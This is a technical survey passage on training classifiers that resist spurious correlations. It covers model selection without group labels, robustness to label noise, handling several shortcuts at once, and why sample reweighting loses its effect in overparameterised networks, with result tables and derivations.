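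These figures cover only the choice of when to stop training. Choosing all the settings this way lowers JTT's worst-group accuracy considerably more, as a comparison of two of the paper's result tables shows. In each cell below, the first number is worst-group accuracy with settings chosen by worst-class accuracy on validation data. The second is with settings chosen by worst-group accuracy on the test set, an upper limit that nobody could reach in practice.

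| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1 / 69.1 | 57.6 / 62.6 | 63.2 / 63.7 | 66.4 / 66.8 | 1.5 |
| LfF | 75.0 / 75.2 | 53.0 / 53.0 | 42.2 / 51.0 | 57.3 / 63.6 | 3.8 |
| JTT | 71.2 / 72.0 | 48.3 / 70.0 | 51.0 / 64.3 | 65.1 / 69.1 | 10.0 |

JTT beats ERM on all four datasets, by 0.6 to 7.4 points, when the settings are chosen ideally, but only on Waterbirds when they are chosen by worst-class accuracy. JTT's poor results in this benchmark therefore come largely from model selection, though its 70.0% on CelebA is uncertain (the standard deviation across runs is 10.2 points).

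Worst-class accuracy works best when the worst group belongs to a class that the model classifies poorly overall. On CelebA, a model that recognises more blond people will usually recognise more blond men. The criterion is much less useful when a shortcut works equally well for every class. If the Waterbirds validation set were distributed like the training set, a rule based only on the background would be right for 95% of waterbirds and 95% of landbirds, giving a worst-class accuracy of 95%. On the actual validation set it would be 50%, because half of the birds are on the wrong background. The loss on Waterbirds is small partly because the people who built the validation set knew about the shortcut.

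The shortcut in the pneumonia X-rays from two sources also works equally well for both classes, but the validation set lacks that advantage. When Yang and colleagues used worst-class accuracy to decide when to stop training, the drop was largest on this dataset, at 6.9 points.

### Groups inferred from the model

If a model's errors can stand in for group labels during training, they might also do so during validation. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) splits the validation set into two environments, for example with EIIL, and then splits each environment by class. With two classes, this gives four substitute groups, and models are selected by their lowest accuracy across these groups. The paper argues that exact group labels are unnecessary as long as the environments differ enough in their mixture of groups.

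Inferring groups only for training is not enough. *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (2024) compares methods on CelebA without group labels for validation, and many of those that infer groups do worse than ERM when models are selected by average accuracy. The paper's own method also uses inferred groups for model selection, but it still did clearly better than the others on the worst group when average accuracy was used instead, so model selection alone can't explain its lead.

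Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, build the inferred groups into the network itself. Their method, neural classification trees (NCT), has these steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier briefly, for one to three epochs.
2. Split each class into an easy leaf, for the training samples that the classifier gets right, and a hard leaf, for those it gets wrong.
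3. Continue training the network to predict the leaf. Each leaf belongs to one class, so the predicted leaf also gives the label.
4. Split the leaves again in the same way, and keep the extra level unless the validation score drops by more than sampling noise would explain.

The hard leaves should collect the conflicting samples. Let α be the share of aligned samples, and suppose the brief training produces a classifier that goes against the shortcut with a small probability ε. Garg and colleagues show that conflicting samples then make up

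(1 − ε)(1 − α) / (εα + (1 − ε)(1 − α))

of its errors. This is 72% for α = 0.95 and ε = 0.02. The share in JTT's error set on Waterbirds was lower, at about 46%, partly because the formula ignores label imbalance. NCT's leaves nevertheless matched the true groups fairly well, with 82% of landbirds on water and 74% of waterbirds on land going to the hard leaf of their class.

#### The substitute score

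To choose settings, Garg and colleagues sort the validation images by predicted leaf and take the lowest accuracy:

pseudo worst-group accuracy = min over leaves j of P(prediction = y | predicted leaf = j).

The formula resembles worst-group accuracy but measures precision. All images in a leaf have the same predicted label, so the accuracy within a waterbird leaf is the fraction of its images that are waterbirds. True worst-group accuracy is the fraction of waterbirds on land that the network recognises. The two can move in opposite directions, as they tended to in the benchmark of Yang and colleagues.

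For NCT, the two scores mostly agreed. Garg and colleagues compared how they ranked the epochs of a training run, using a rank correlation that is 1 when the order is identical. It was 0.87 on Waterbirds, 0.92 on CelebA and 0.90 on a five-class version of Colored MNIST, but 0.43 on a set of handwritten digits in which eights were rare. ERM already classified most of those eights correctly, so the early errors did not separate them cleanly from the other digits. The paper uses the score to rank hyperparameters, and correlations across epochs within a run are only indirect evidence that it can do that.

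The next table compares worst-group accuracies from the paper, many of which come from earlier publications. GEORGE is an older method that clusters the features of an ERM network, trains with group DRO on the clusters, and selects the model with the highest worst-cluster accuracy.

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | Colored MNIST, five classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 63.3 | 40.3 | 0.0 |
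| GEORGE | None | 76.2 | 53.7 | 76.4 |
| NCT | None | 88.0 | 86.1 | 72.9 |
| JTT | Validation | 86.7 | 81.1 | 74.5 |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 90.7 | 89.3 | 78.5 |

NCT does about as well without group labels as JTT does with them. Garg and colleagues don't report a run of NCT tuned with true labels, so how much it would gain from them is unknown. The Waterbirds and Colored MNIST validation sets both lack the correlation found in training, so someone who didn't know the shortcut could not have assembled them. CelebA is the fairer test. NCT scores five points higher than JTT there, which is the best evidence that tuning on inferred groups can work.

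The approach uses the same early errors to define the groups for training and validation. If those errors miss the conflicting samples, both sets of groups will be wrong, but the validation score may still look good. True labels don't have this weakness.

### Synthetic validation images

When every training image is bias-aligned, a validation set split off from the training data contains no conflicting images. In *BiasEdit*, Seo, Park and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of checkpoint matters in this case. They trained each method on a fully biased version of Waterbirds and picked one checkpoint by ordinary validation accuracy and another by accuracy on the conflicting test images. They say several earlier papers, including *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation*, selected models the second way. SelecMix, in the third row, creates new training images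 by blending existing ones.

| Method | Ordinary validation: conflicting | Ordinary validation: aligned | Chosen on test images: conflicting | Chosen on test images: aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 21.7 | 95.1 | 34.2 | 93.7 |
| LfF | 39.9 | 83.5 | 71.6 | 63.6 |
| SelecMix | 54.7 | 84.2 | 83.7 | 27.9 |
| BiasEdit | 58.3 | 91.5 | 69.0 | 83.1 |

Selecting checkpoints on the test images raises LfF's lead over ERM on conflicting images from 18 to 37 points. It also favors networks that have learned the shortcut in reverse. SelecMix's selected checkpoint gets 27.9% of the aligned images right, below the 50% expected from guessing between two labels, so selecting by worst-group accuracy would have ruled it out.

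Seo and colleagues propose generating the conflicting images that the training set lacks. A vision-language model lists keywords for every training image. For each class, their method takes the keywords that are more common in that class than in the others, excludes the class name, and picks the one most informative about the label. In Waterbirds, it picks "forest" for landbirds and "water" for waterbirds. An image editor then changes the background or the bird to produce images that break the correlation between the two.

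Seo and colleagues mainly use these pictures for training, with results in the last row of the table. They also suggest building a validation set from them, but their main comparison selects models only in the two ways shown, so how close this would come to tuning with true labels remains untested. Nobody has to know the shortcut beforehand, as long as it appears in the vision-language model's output. A shortcut without an obvious keyword, such as a faint artefact from one hospital's scanner, would probably remain in the edited pictures, and a network that relied on it would still score well on them.

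## When does a high loss mean something other than a broken shortcut?

Well-chosen settings don't help if the biased model has high losses on samples that don't conflict with the bias. This happens when the shortcut is weak, as in the glasses experiment, where a high loss mostly meant that a face was hard to classify. A harmless bias produces no gap in the losses. Wrong labels, several shortcuts at once and a lack of any bias-conflicting samples also cause failures, and each needs a different fix.

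### Wrong labels fill the error set

Suppose annotators mislabeled a random 10% of the Waterbirds training images, and the biased model always predicts the label that matches the background. Its error set then contains every image whose background disagrees with the given label.

| Images | Correct label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| 4,555 bias-aligned | 4,099, not in the error set | 456, in the error set |
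| 240 bias-conflicting | 216, in the error set | 24, not in the error set |

The error set has 672 images, of which 456 (68%) are labelling mistakes and 216 (32%) are real minority samples. Another 24 minority samples are missing from it because their wrong labels match the background.

With two labels, a noise rate η and an aligned share α, the mistakes make up

ηα / (ηα + (1 − η)(1 − α))

of the error set. This is one half when η = 1 − α, so 5% noise is enough here. At 30% noise the figure is 89%. If 99.5% of the samples are aligned, half the error set is noise as soon as one label in 200 is wrong.

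Upweighting makes this much worse. About 350 of the mistakes are landbirds on land mislabeled as waterbirds. With JTT's factor of 100, they count as about 35,000 images, compared with 3,148 correctly labeled landbirds on land. The second network therefore mostly learns to classify landbirds on land as waterbirds.

In *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty*, Lee and colleagues (2022) flipped labels at random and measured worst-group accuracy. The last row shows their own method, END.

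| Method | Waterbirds, no noise | 10% | 20% | 30% | CelebA, no noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.7 | 64.8 | 64.9 | 62.9 | 48.7 | 47.7 | 48.0 | 48.5 |
| LfF | 71.0 | 71.0 | 72.6 | 66.0 | 78.8 | 8.0 | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| JTT | 84.6 | 56.5 | 6.0 | 2.7 | 82.2 | 74.8 | 24.5 | 15.1 |
| END | 82.8 | 84.2 | 83.2 | 81.8 | 82.6 | 79.7 | 81.1 | 77.8 |

JTT falls below ERM on Waterbirds at 10% noise. At 20%, even its average accuracy is only 13.5%, so it has learned the two labels nearly in reverse, which is consistent with the calculation. The calculation overestimates the harm at 10%, where average accuracy is still 67.0%. LfF holds up on Waterbirds, but its performance drops sharply on CelebA at the lowest noise level, and Oh and colleagues don't explain the difference. ERM loses little on either dataset.

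#### The same problem without a shortcut

High-loss samples can mislead training even when nobody is trying to remove a shortcut. Selective Backprop is meant to speed up training by skipping most samples the network already fits. In *When does loss-based prioritization fail?*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2021) tested it on CIFAR-10 after damaging part of the training data. They gave some images random labels, shuffled the pixels of others, or replaced the pixels with random noise. The table gives test error in percent.

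| Training data | Ordinary training | Train on about half the samples | Train on about a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 4.28 | 4.26 | 4.39 |
| 50% random labels | 13.27 | 14.66 | 33.73 |
| 50% shuffled pixels | 6.88 | 7.71 | 9.95 |
| 50% random-noise images | 6.72 | 8.47 | 17.92 |

Skipping two thirds of the samples barely raises the error on clean data, but it more than doubles the error when half the labels are random. Hu and colleagues tracked which samples the method selected and found that it consistently selected a higher proportion of damaged images than the dataset contained.

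### Using uncertainty instead of loss

A more noise-resistant first network does not solve the problem for JTT. Such a network rejects the wrong labels, which is exactly what puts those samples into the error set. END therefore ignores the given label when it selects samples, and uses the entropy of the network's prediction:

H = −Σ p ln p, summed over all labels.

When a network gives "landbird" a probability of 95% for a landbird in a forest, the loss is 0.05 if the label is right and 3.00 if it is wrong. The entropy is 0.20 in both cases because it doesn't depend on the label. For comparison, an even guess between two labels has an entropy of 0.69. For a linear model, Oh and colleagues prove that wrong labels are more common among high-loss samples than in the data as a whole, but not among the highest-entropy samples.

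However, a waterbird in the same forest also has an entropy of 0.20 if the network relies only on the background. Entropy distinguishes this image only if the network has learned enough about birds to lower its confidence. END therefore requires a less biased first network than LfF does. Oh and colleagues train this network with the loss 2 − 2p (twice the GCE loss at q = 1) and a penalty for confident predictions, and they average the predictions of several versions saved during training. They then repeat the most uncertain samples when training a second network, as in JTT.

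END's accuracy barely changes with noise, though it is about two points lower than JTT's on clean Waterbirds data. On Waterbirds with 30% noise, up to 30% of the selected samples came from the minority groups, which make up 5% of the data.

Oh and colleagues also tried END on measurements of how strongly drugs bind to proteins, where the noise comes from differing laboratory conditions. On one such dataset, the worst group's mean squared error was 0.86 with ERM, 0.79 with END, and 1.20 with a method that repeats the samples with the highest loss.

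Selecting samples by entropy doesn't help with every kind of corrupted data. Hu and colleagues tried it in Selective Backprop, and with 50% random labels the network reached their target error using half as many samples as ordinary training. With 50% random-noise images, selection by entropy did slightly worse than selection by loss. A network is probably unsure about a picture of pure noise, so selecting for uncertainty would pick it too.

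### Correcting labels by a vote among neighbours

Another approach is to repair the labels before using the error set as usual. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024) does this for methods that retrain only the last layer. It replaces each sample's label with the majority label among the k samples with the most similar features.

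If all the neighbours belong to the same true class, random labelling mistakes rarely make the majority label wrong. With 11 neighbours, the majority label is wrong 1.2% of the time at 20% noise and 7.8% at 30%. Using more neighbours lowers these error rates, and Stromberg and colleagues found that the best number of neighbours grew with the noise.

They combined the vote with SELF and with their own method, RAD, which upweights the examples that a heavily regularised linear classifier misclassifies. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

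| Method | No noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SELF | 92.8 | 7.6 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| SELF after the vote | 92.7 | 89.6 | 88.2 | 82.4 |
| RAD | 91.2 | 79.3 | 50.7 | 19.5 |
| RAD after the vote | 90.9 | 90.7 | 89.9 | 86.9 |

SELF collapses at 10% noise because it retrains only on misclassified samples and, in the version tested here, keeps those with the highest loss. RAD also keeps the correctly classified samples, so it collapses at a higher noise level. On CelebA, RAD scored 81.8% at 10% noise and 0% at 20%. Adding the vote raised the score at 20% noise to 82.3%.

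These results depend on features from a network trained on clean labels, and only the data for retraining the last layer were noisy. When a later study added noise to the whole pipeline, RAD with the vote fell to 68.9% on Waterbirds at 30% noise, 18 points below the figure in the table.

The outlier filter that Chen and colleagues added to JTT is a more modest repair because it removes suspicious samples without correcting them. It removed 1,821 samples from the MultiNLI error set. At the error rates from their manual check, about 180 of those were mislabeled, as are nearly 16,000 of the other training examples. Many of these may not be in the error set, but the filter probably leaves most mistakes in the training data. Its small gain on MultiNLI's worst group is therefore weak evidence about how much a thorough cleaning would help.

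### Weights from optimal transport

*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces POTER, a method that weights samples without using their losses. POTER compares the training images with a small reference set of validation images that have correct labels and group labels. For Waterbirds, the standard reference set is the 599 validation images in the two bias-conflicting groups.

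Optimal transport is the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another, given a cost for moving weight between any two points. POTER uses the squared distance between two images' features as the cost and forbids moves between images with different labels. It then computes a number fᵢ for each training image, which says how much the total cost would rise if that image had more weight. The image's weight in training is

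wᵢ ∝ exp(−fᵢ/τ),

where a smaller τ makes the weights more unequal. POTER finally rescales the weights so that each class has the same total.

A landbird in a forest, mislabelled as a waterbird, can only move towards reference waterbirds. Its features are far from theirs, so f is high and the weight is low. An ordinary waterbird on a lake gets a low weight for a similar reason. A real waterbird in a forest is close to the reference images, so it gets a high weight.

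On clean data, the average weights are 0.31 for landbirds on land, 6.32 for landbirds on water, 10.19 for waterbirds on land and 1.87 for waterbirds on water. Weighting lowers the share of waterbirds among images with water backgrounds from 85% to 63% and raises it among those with land backgrounds from under 2% to 34%, so the background is still informative, but much less so.

When Jo and colleagues replaced the optimal transport calculation with the distance to the nearest reference images, worst-group accuracy fell from 90.9% to 76.7%. Any number of training images can be close to the same reference image, but in optimal transport they have to share its limited weight.

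The next table gives worst-group accuracy with noise throughout training. In the columns for rare groups, Jo and colleagues flipped 60% of the labels in the minority groups and none elsewhere.

| Method | Waterbirds, no noise | 30% of all labels | 60% in rare groups | CelebA, no noise | 30% of all labels | 60% in rare groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6 | 52.2 | – | 89.3 | 54.8 | – |
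| AFR | 88.3 | 52.9 | – | 80.9 | 58.8 | – |
| RAD after the vote | 91.0 | 68.9 | 7.5 | 83.9 | 70.2 | 63.7 |
| POTER | 90.9 | 85.3 | 78.3 | 90.4 | 78.2 | 84.8 |

Even group DRO, which has a group label for every training sample, loses more than 34 points on both datasets. If it forms its groups from the given labels, the group "waterbird on land" contains about 1,049 landbirds and 39 waterbirds with 30% label noise, so group DRO concentrates mostly on mislabeled landbirds.

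The vote among neighbours fails when wrong labels are concentrated in rare groups. At 60% noise, most waterbirds on land have the wrong label, and the vote gives the rest the wrong label too. POTER avoids this because its reference labels are correct. On CivilComments, where the main imbalance is between the two labels, AFR, POTER and RAD with the vote all scored about 63% at 30% noise.

POTER needs more information than the methods it beats appear to use, although most of them also rely on group labels for tuning. The reference set can be small and can contain mistakes. With 60 images, POTER still reached 89.8% accuracy on clean Waterbirds data. With 30% noise in the reference labels, about 60% of the images labeled as waterbirds were landbirds, but worst-group accuracy was 82.5%. For the test with noise in all groups, Jo and colleagues changed the reference set, adding as many aligned images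 as conflicting ones within each class. In practice, engineers would need to know what kind of noise their data contained before they could make the same choice.

### Several shortcuts at once

So far, every sample has been either bias-aligned or bias-conflicting. With several shortcuts, most samples are both. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, built a dataset called Biased MNIST to study this. Each image is a three-by-three grid with a digit in one cell, and seven spurious attributes correlate with the digit:

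- its colour
- its position
- the background colour
- the shape of the distracting objects in the other cells
- the colour of those objects
- the type of texture
- the colour of the texture

Each attribute has ten possible values and takes the digit's usual value in 70% of the training images.

If the attributes vary independently, all seven agree with the digit in only 8% of images, and all seven disagree in about one image in 5,000. Nearly all the rest agree with some shortcuts and contradict others. Most of the ten million combinations of attribute values also never occur in training, which severely limits methods based on groups.

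The table gives accuracy averaged over groups for CelebA and accuracy on unbiased test data for Biased MNIST. GQA-OOD is a set of questions about images, and its score averages accuracy on frequent and rare answers.

| Method | Biased MNIST | CelebA | GQA-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 42.0 | 80.3 | 44.8 |
| LfF | 56.6 | 77.8 | 45.1 |
| Upweighting small groups, with labels | 30.1 | 87.4 | 30.0 |
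| Group DRO, with labels | 27.2 | 88.5 | 26.4 |

On Biased MNIST, the two methods that use group labels received labels for one attribute at a time, and their scores are averages over the seven attributes. They relied less on the labelled attribute but continued to use the unlabelled ones. Labelling more attributes did not solve the problem, and even with all seven labelled, they did worse than standard training.

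LfF does not need a list of shortcuts, which may explain its 15-point gain. A digit that contradicts several shortcuts the biased network has learned should have a higher loss, and so a higher weight, than one that contradicts a single shortcut. But LfF did not repeat this gain on the other two datasets. On CelebA, its published setting of q = 0.7 gave 86% accuracy on blond men but low accuracy on everyone else, and Shrestha and colleagues had to lower q to 0.1.

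Which shortcuts matter also depends on the network. At first, accuracy differed by only 2 to 9 points between images with the digit in usual and unusual positions. When the researchers added layers that give the network access to coordinates, the gaps grew to between 11 and 26 points.

#### Whac-A-Mole

Suppressing one shortcut can increase the harm from another. Li and colleagues (2023) documented this and named it the Whac-A-Mole effect. One dataset they used was a version of UrbanCars with two shortcuts, the background and a nearby object. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) trained a model with JTT on this version and found that JTT removed the accuracy gap for unusual backgrounds but widened the gap for unusual objects to 16.4 points.

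Alavi explains the effect with a linear model in which every feature votes for a label. In one version, a feature that agrees with the label in a fraction ρ of the training samples votes with strength ln(ρ/(1 − ρ)). Suppose the core feature agrees with the label in 90% of training samples, the background in 95% and the object in 92%, which gives strengths of 2.20, 2.94 and 2.44. The classifier is right when the votes for the correct label outweigh those against it. The table assumes the core feature is intact, and its last column shows the result after training on images with random backgrounds.

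| Image | Total vote, both shortcuts in use | Total vote, background suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Both agree with the label | 7.58 | 4.64 |
| Only the background disagrees | 1.70 | 4.64 |
| Only the object disagrees | 2.70 | −0.25 |
| Both disagree | −3.19 | −0.25 |

The classifier starts to misclassify images in which only the object conflicts with the label, because the background had been helping to outweigh the object. It relies on the object no more than before. The worst case still improves, from −3.19 to −0.25, and Alavi proves that in this model worst-group accuracy never falls when training suppresses another shortcut. Consistent with this, JTT's worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 71.2%, compared with 20.0% for ERM.

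Real networks mostly behave as the model predicts. Alavi added a watermark to Waterbirds as a second shortcut. Randomising the backgrounds raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. The drop was much larger for pictures of cats and dogs with four planted shortcuts, each stronger than the core feature. Suppressing a shortcut there lowered accuracy by an average of 32.7 points on images where that shortcut had been helping and another was misleading.

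JTT had a worst-group accuracy of 0.2% on the images of cats and dogs. Each of the four shortcuts was misleading in 5% of the 8,000 training images. The expected number of images in which all four were misleading is therefore 0.05, so in practice JTT had no such images to upweight.

#### Suppressing the shortcuts one by one

Alavi's repair, PEEL, edits the training images in rounds. In each round, it tries several kinds of edit, such as a new background, and measures how much each one changes the network's output. If an edit has a clear effect and leaves the object intact, PEEL adds it to the training data. The procedure stops when no remaining edit has more effect than a harmless one, such as a slight crop. Measuring the change in output matters because, with eight shortcuts, a single edit rarely changed the predicted label, and a test based on labels often missed all eight shortcuts.

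One variant chooses the edits by comparing images that the network misclassifies or classifies with low confidence to images that it classifies confidently. A vision-language model describes how the two groups differ. In one run on the watermarked birds, the watermark appeared in these descriptions only after the network had stopped relying on the background.

The variant reached 94.1% worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars with exact editing tools for the background and the object. It reached 72.0% with a general image editor, about the same as JTT. Only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the background. Edits that damage the bird can also lower accuracy sharply. When training randomised only the backgrounds on the watermarked data, replacing the bird in 5% of the images without changing the label cut worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%.

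*Multi Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (2025) changes the network instead of the images. It first trains the network to represent several spurious attributes explicitly, then fine-tunes it to make its output less sensitive to them.

### No bias-conflicting samples

If every waterbird in the training set is on water and every landbird is on land, a network that uses only the background can fit all the labels. Any remaining errors come from unclear pictures or wrong labels. Upweighting those images doesn't show the network a waterbird on land, because the training set contains none.

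Seo and colleagues tested this case on four datasets. On Colored MNIST, ERM classified 0.56% of the conflicting images correctly and LfF 1.13%, well below the 10% expected from guessing. On Waterbirds, LfF raised accuracy on conflicting images but lowered it on aligned ones. Strengthening LfF's biased network with Lee and colleagues' method increased both effects, giving accuracies of 63.1% on conflicting images and 48.4% on aligned ones.

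BiasEdit edits images to supply the missing combinations. The table compares editing with generating new images from edited captions. Each score is the average of the accuracies on conflicting and aligned images, for models selected using ordinary biased validation data.

| Dataset | ERM | LfF | ERM with generated images | ERM with edited images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 50.3 | 50.6 | 69.1 | 94.0 |
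| BFFHQ, faces | 68.6 | 68.7 | 62.0 | 80.7 |
| Dogs and cats, fur colour | 58.7 | 56.9 | 61.8 | 78.0 |
| Waterbirds | 58.4 | 61.7 | 62.0 | 74.9 |

Generating images from scratch gave much smaller gains and made the face classifier worse. A caption leaves out details such as the pose and the camera angle, so the new pictures differ from the originals in many ways, whereas editing keeps most of the original image. Generated pictures may also introduce a new shortcut if the network can tell them from real ones.

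The edited dataset is larger than the original, but little of the improvement comes from its size. When Seo and colleagues used a random subset of it the same size as the original, the score fell by less than 1.5 points on three datasets and by 4.9 points on dogs and cats.

The better kind of edit depends on the dataset. On Colored MNIST, changing only the colour gave 94.4%, while changing only the digit gave 63.1%. On Waterbirds, changing the bird gave 72.0% and changing the background gave 66.9%. Using both kinds of edit gave the best result on every dataset except Colored MNIST, where it was slightly worse than changing only the colour.

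The edits work because they add information that is missing from both the training data and the samples' losses. The class name identifies the bird, not the background, as the core feature, and the pretrained models encode what a waterbird in a forest looks like.

### Conditions, symptoms and repairs

| Condition | Symptom | Known repair |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels throughout the data | Most of the error set is mislabelled, and average accuracy can collapse along with worst-group accuracy | Select samples by entropy, correct labels by a vote among neighbours, or use optimal-transport weights |
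| Wrong labels concentrated in rare groups | Accuracy on those groups collapses even though few labels are wrong overall | Optimal-transport weights with a trusted reference set |
| Unreadable inputs | The method keeps selecting the same useless samples, and test error rises | Remove them before training, since entropy may select them too |
| Several shortcuts | Accuracy falls on samples that contradict one shortcut after training suppresses another | Suppress the shortcuts one by one with edited images, and test every combination |
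| No bias-conflicting samples | Accuracy is high on training and validation data, and upweighting does little or lowers accuracy on aligned samples | Edit images to create the missing combinations |

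## Why can upweighting lose its effect as training goes on?

Even a good error set can end up making no difference. Most modern networks are overparameterised, meaning that they have more parameters than training samples and can fit every sample. If some parameters θ bring every loss to zero, they also minimise the weighted total

J(θ) = Σᵢ wᵢ · ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ)

for any positive weights wᵢ, because every term is zero. In a small model, weights matter because the model has to make errors somewhere. A straight line fitted to curved data, for example, passes closer to the points with higher weights. A curve flexible enough to pass through every point involves no such trade-off.

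Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights lose their effect in practice. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with 5,000 images of each, and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs, but after 1,000 epochs no clear relation remained. Models with different weights then agreed about as often as models that differed only in their random starting point. The effect also faded when they fine-tuned BERT to recognise paraphrases.

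### One solution for every weighting

An overparameterised model has many solutions that fit all the data. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for overparameterised linear models with squared loss, weights don't affect which of these solutions training reaches. The theorem covers any method that multiplies the samples' losses by weights, even if the weights change at every step. This includes group DRO, the second stage of JTT and the debiased network in LfF.

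The model's output is θ·x, the sum of the features, each multiplied by its parameter. The loss is ½(θ·x − y)², and a gradient step of size η is

θ ← θ − η · Σᵢ qᵢ (θ·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ,

where qᵢ is the current weight of sample i. Suppose that the inputs are linearly independent (none is a combination of the others) and that the training loss goes to zero. Then θ converges to a point that depends on the data and the starting point, but not on the weights.

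An example with two samples and three features shows why upweighting can lose its effect. The third feature is a detail that appears in only one photograph, such as an oddly shaped branch.

| Training image | Bird | Background | Branch | Label y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, waterbird on water | 1 | 2 | 0 | +1 |
| x₂, landbird on water | −1 | 2 | 4 | −1 |

1. Every step adds some multiple of x₁ and some multiple of x₂ to θ. The weights change only the multiples. Starting from zero, θ therefore always has the form a·x₁ + b·x₂, which describes a plane in three-dimensional space.
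2. The parameters that fit both images form a line, (1/3 + 2s, 1/3 − s, −1/3 + s) for any number s. At s = 1/3 this is (1, 0, 0), the ideal classifier, which uses only the bird.
3. The plane and the line meet at one point. Fitting both labels requires 5a + 3b = 1 and 3a + 21b = −1, so a = 1/4 and b = −1/12, which gives θ = (1/3, 1/3, −1/3).
4. Training never leaves the plane, and as the loss goes to zero θ approaches the line. It must therefore approach the point where they meet.

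With n samples, the plane becomes an n-dimensional space, which still contains exactly one solution that fits all the data. ERM weights all samples equally, so every other weighting leads to the same solution as ERM.

In this example, the solution misclassifies a new landbird on water without the branch. The image has features (−1, 2, 0) and gets an output of +1/3, so the model labels it a waterbird. The model fits the training landbird only by using the branch. The ideal classifier also fits both images, but it lies outside the plane, so no weighting can reach it.

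The next table gives the output for the new landbird under three weightings. A negative output is correct.

| Weight of waterbird / landbird | After one step of size 0.05 | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.1 | +0.11 | +0.33 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | −0.05 | +0.33 |
| 0.1 / 0.9 | −0.21 | +0.33 |

Upweighting the bias-conflicting landbird helps at first, and further training undoes the benefit.

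A second theorem shows that the training loss reaches zero if the weights settle at positive values and the steps are small. With fixed weights, each step reduces the weighted loss by at least a fraction η·q\*·λ, where q\* is the smallest weight and λ depends only on the inputs. A very small weight can therefore slow training without changing where it ends.

Zhai and colleagues demonstrated this by training a 784-parameter linear model on six MNIST images, five zeros and a one. They used ERM, fixed weights that balanced the two digits, and group DRO. All three training losses went to zero, and the models converged to the same parameters. Group DRO's weights settled at positive values, as the second theorem requires. *Contextures* (2025) restates the result and notes that it also holds for other gradient methods, such as Adam, if the training loss reaches zero.

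### Wide networks and classification

The result extends to very wide networks with squared loss. For any input, the difference between the outputs of a weighted network and an ERM network shrinks at least as fast as the width to the power −1/4. The proof relies on the neural tangent kernel regime, in which a network behaves like a linear model with fixed features. Zhai and colleagues also initialize the last layer to zero, and by their formulas only that layer then contributes to the kernel, so their limiting network in effect trains one linear layer on random features. An ordinary network learns new features, and the theorem does not cover the possibility that sample weights early in training change which ones it learns.

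Classification needs a different argument, since cross-entropy never quite reaches zero. It keeps falling as the parameters grow, and for a linear model only their direction affects the predicted label. When a sample's margin m is large, its loss is about e^(−m), and a weight w changes this to

w · e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w)).

A weight of 100 therefore has the same effect as a fixed shift of 4.6 units in the margin, which matters a lot when margins are around 2 and very little when they are around 100. Zhai and colleagues prove that if the sample weights settle at positive values, the direction of a linear classifier converges to that of the max-margin classifier, which makes the smallest margin in the training set as large as possible and doesn't depend on the sample weights. They don't prove this for wide networks without regularisation, because the linear approximation breaks down as the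 parameters grow.

### How long does the effect last?

Training converges to the max-margin classifier extremely slowly. When Zhai and colleagues trained their MNIST model with the logistic loss, the weighted and unweighted directions were still about 0.06 apart after 10 million epochs. By then the gradient was too small for the computer to represent.

An earlier analysis puts more emphasis on this slow phase. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, also find that weights don't change the limit for separable data, but they work out how weights affect the way there. For a linear classifier after t steps, they bound the distance from the max-margin direction by a constant times

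(ln n + D + M) / (γ\* · ln t),

where n is the number of samples, M is the largest weight allowed, γ\* is the best possible margin and D measures how far the weights are from an ideal set. Halving this bound means squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. The ideal weights are usually largest for the samples closest to the decision boundary, so upweighting hard samples can speed up training.

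Xu and colleagues also derive a bound on test error for cases where the test and training distributions differ. The bound favours larger weights for samples that are more common at test time than in training, because larger weights move the decision boundary away from those samples. By this analysis, weighting can improve a network trained for a limited time, as every network is in practice.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) show the early benefit of upweighting in a small experiment in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*. They trained a network on four digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10. With the ordinary loss, the network learned to tell the common digits apart by step 40, common from rare digits by step 150, and the two rare digits from each other only at step 183. With a weighted loss, it had made balanced progress on all four by step 70.

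Their simplified model explains the delay. If common classes have R times as many samples as rare ones, ordinary training takes √R times as long to learn the last distinction as the first. Weights proportional to 1/√(class size) reduce this ratio to

√2 · √(R + 1) / (√R + 1),

which is always below 1.42. For R = 10, it falls from 3.16 to 1.13. The final solution is the same either way. The model uses squared loss and treats each sample's features as free parameters, so it describes fitting the training data and says nothing about test accuracy. In the experiment, though, test accuracy on the rare digits also rose much earlier with weights.

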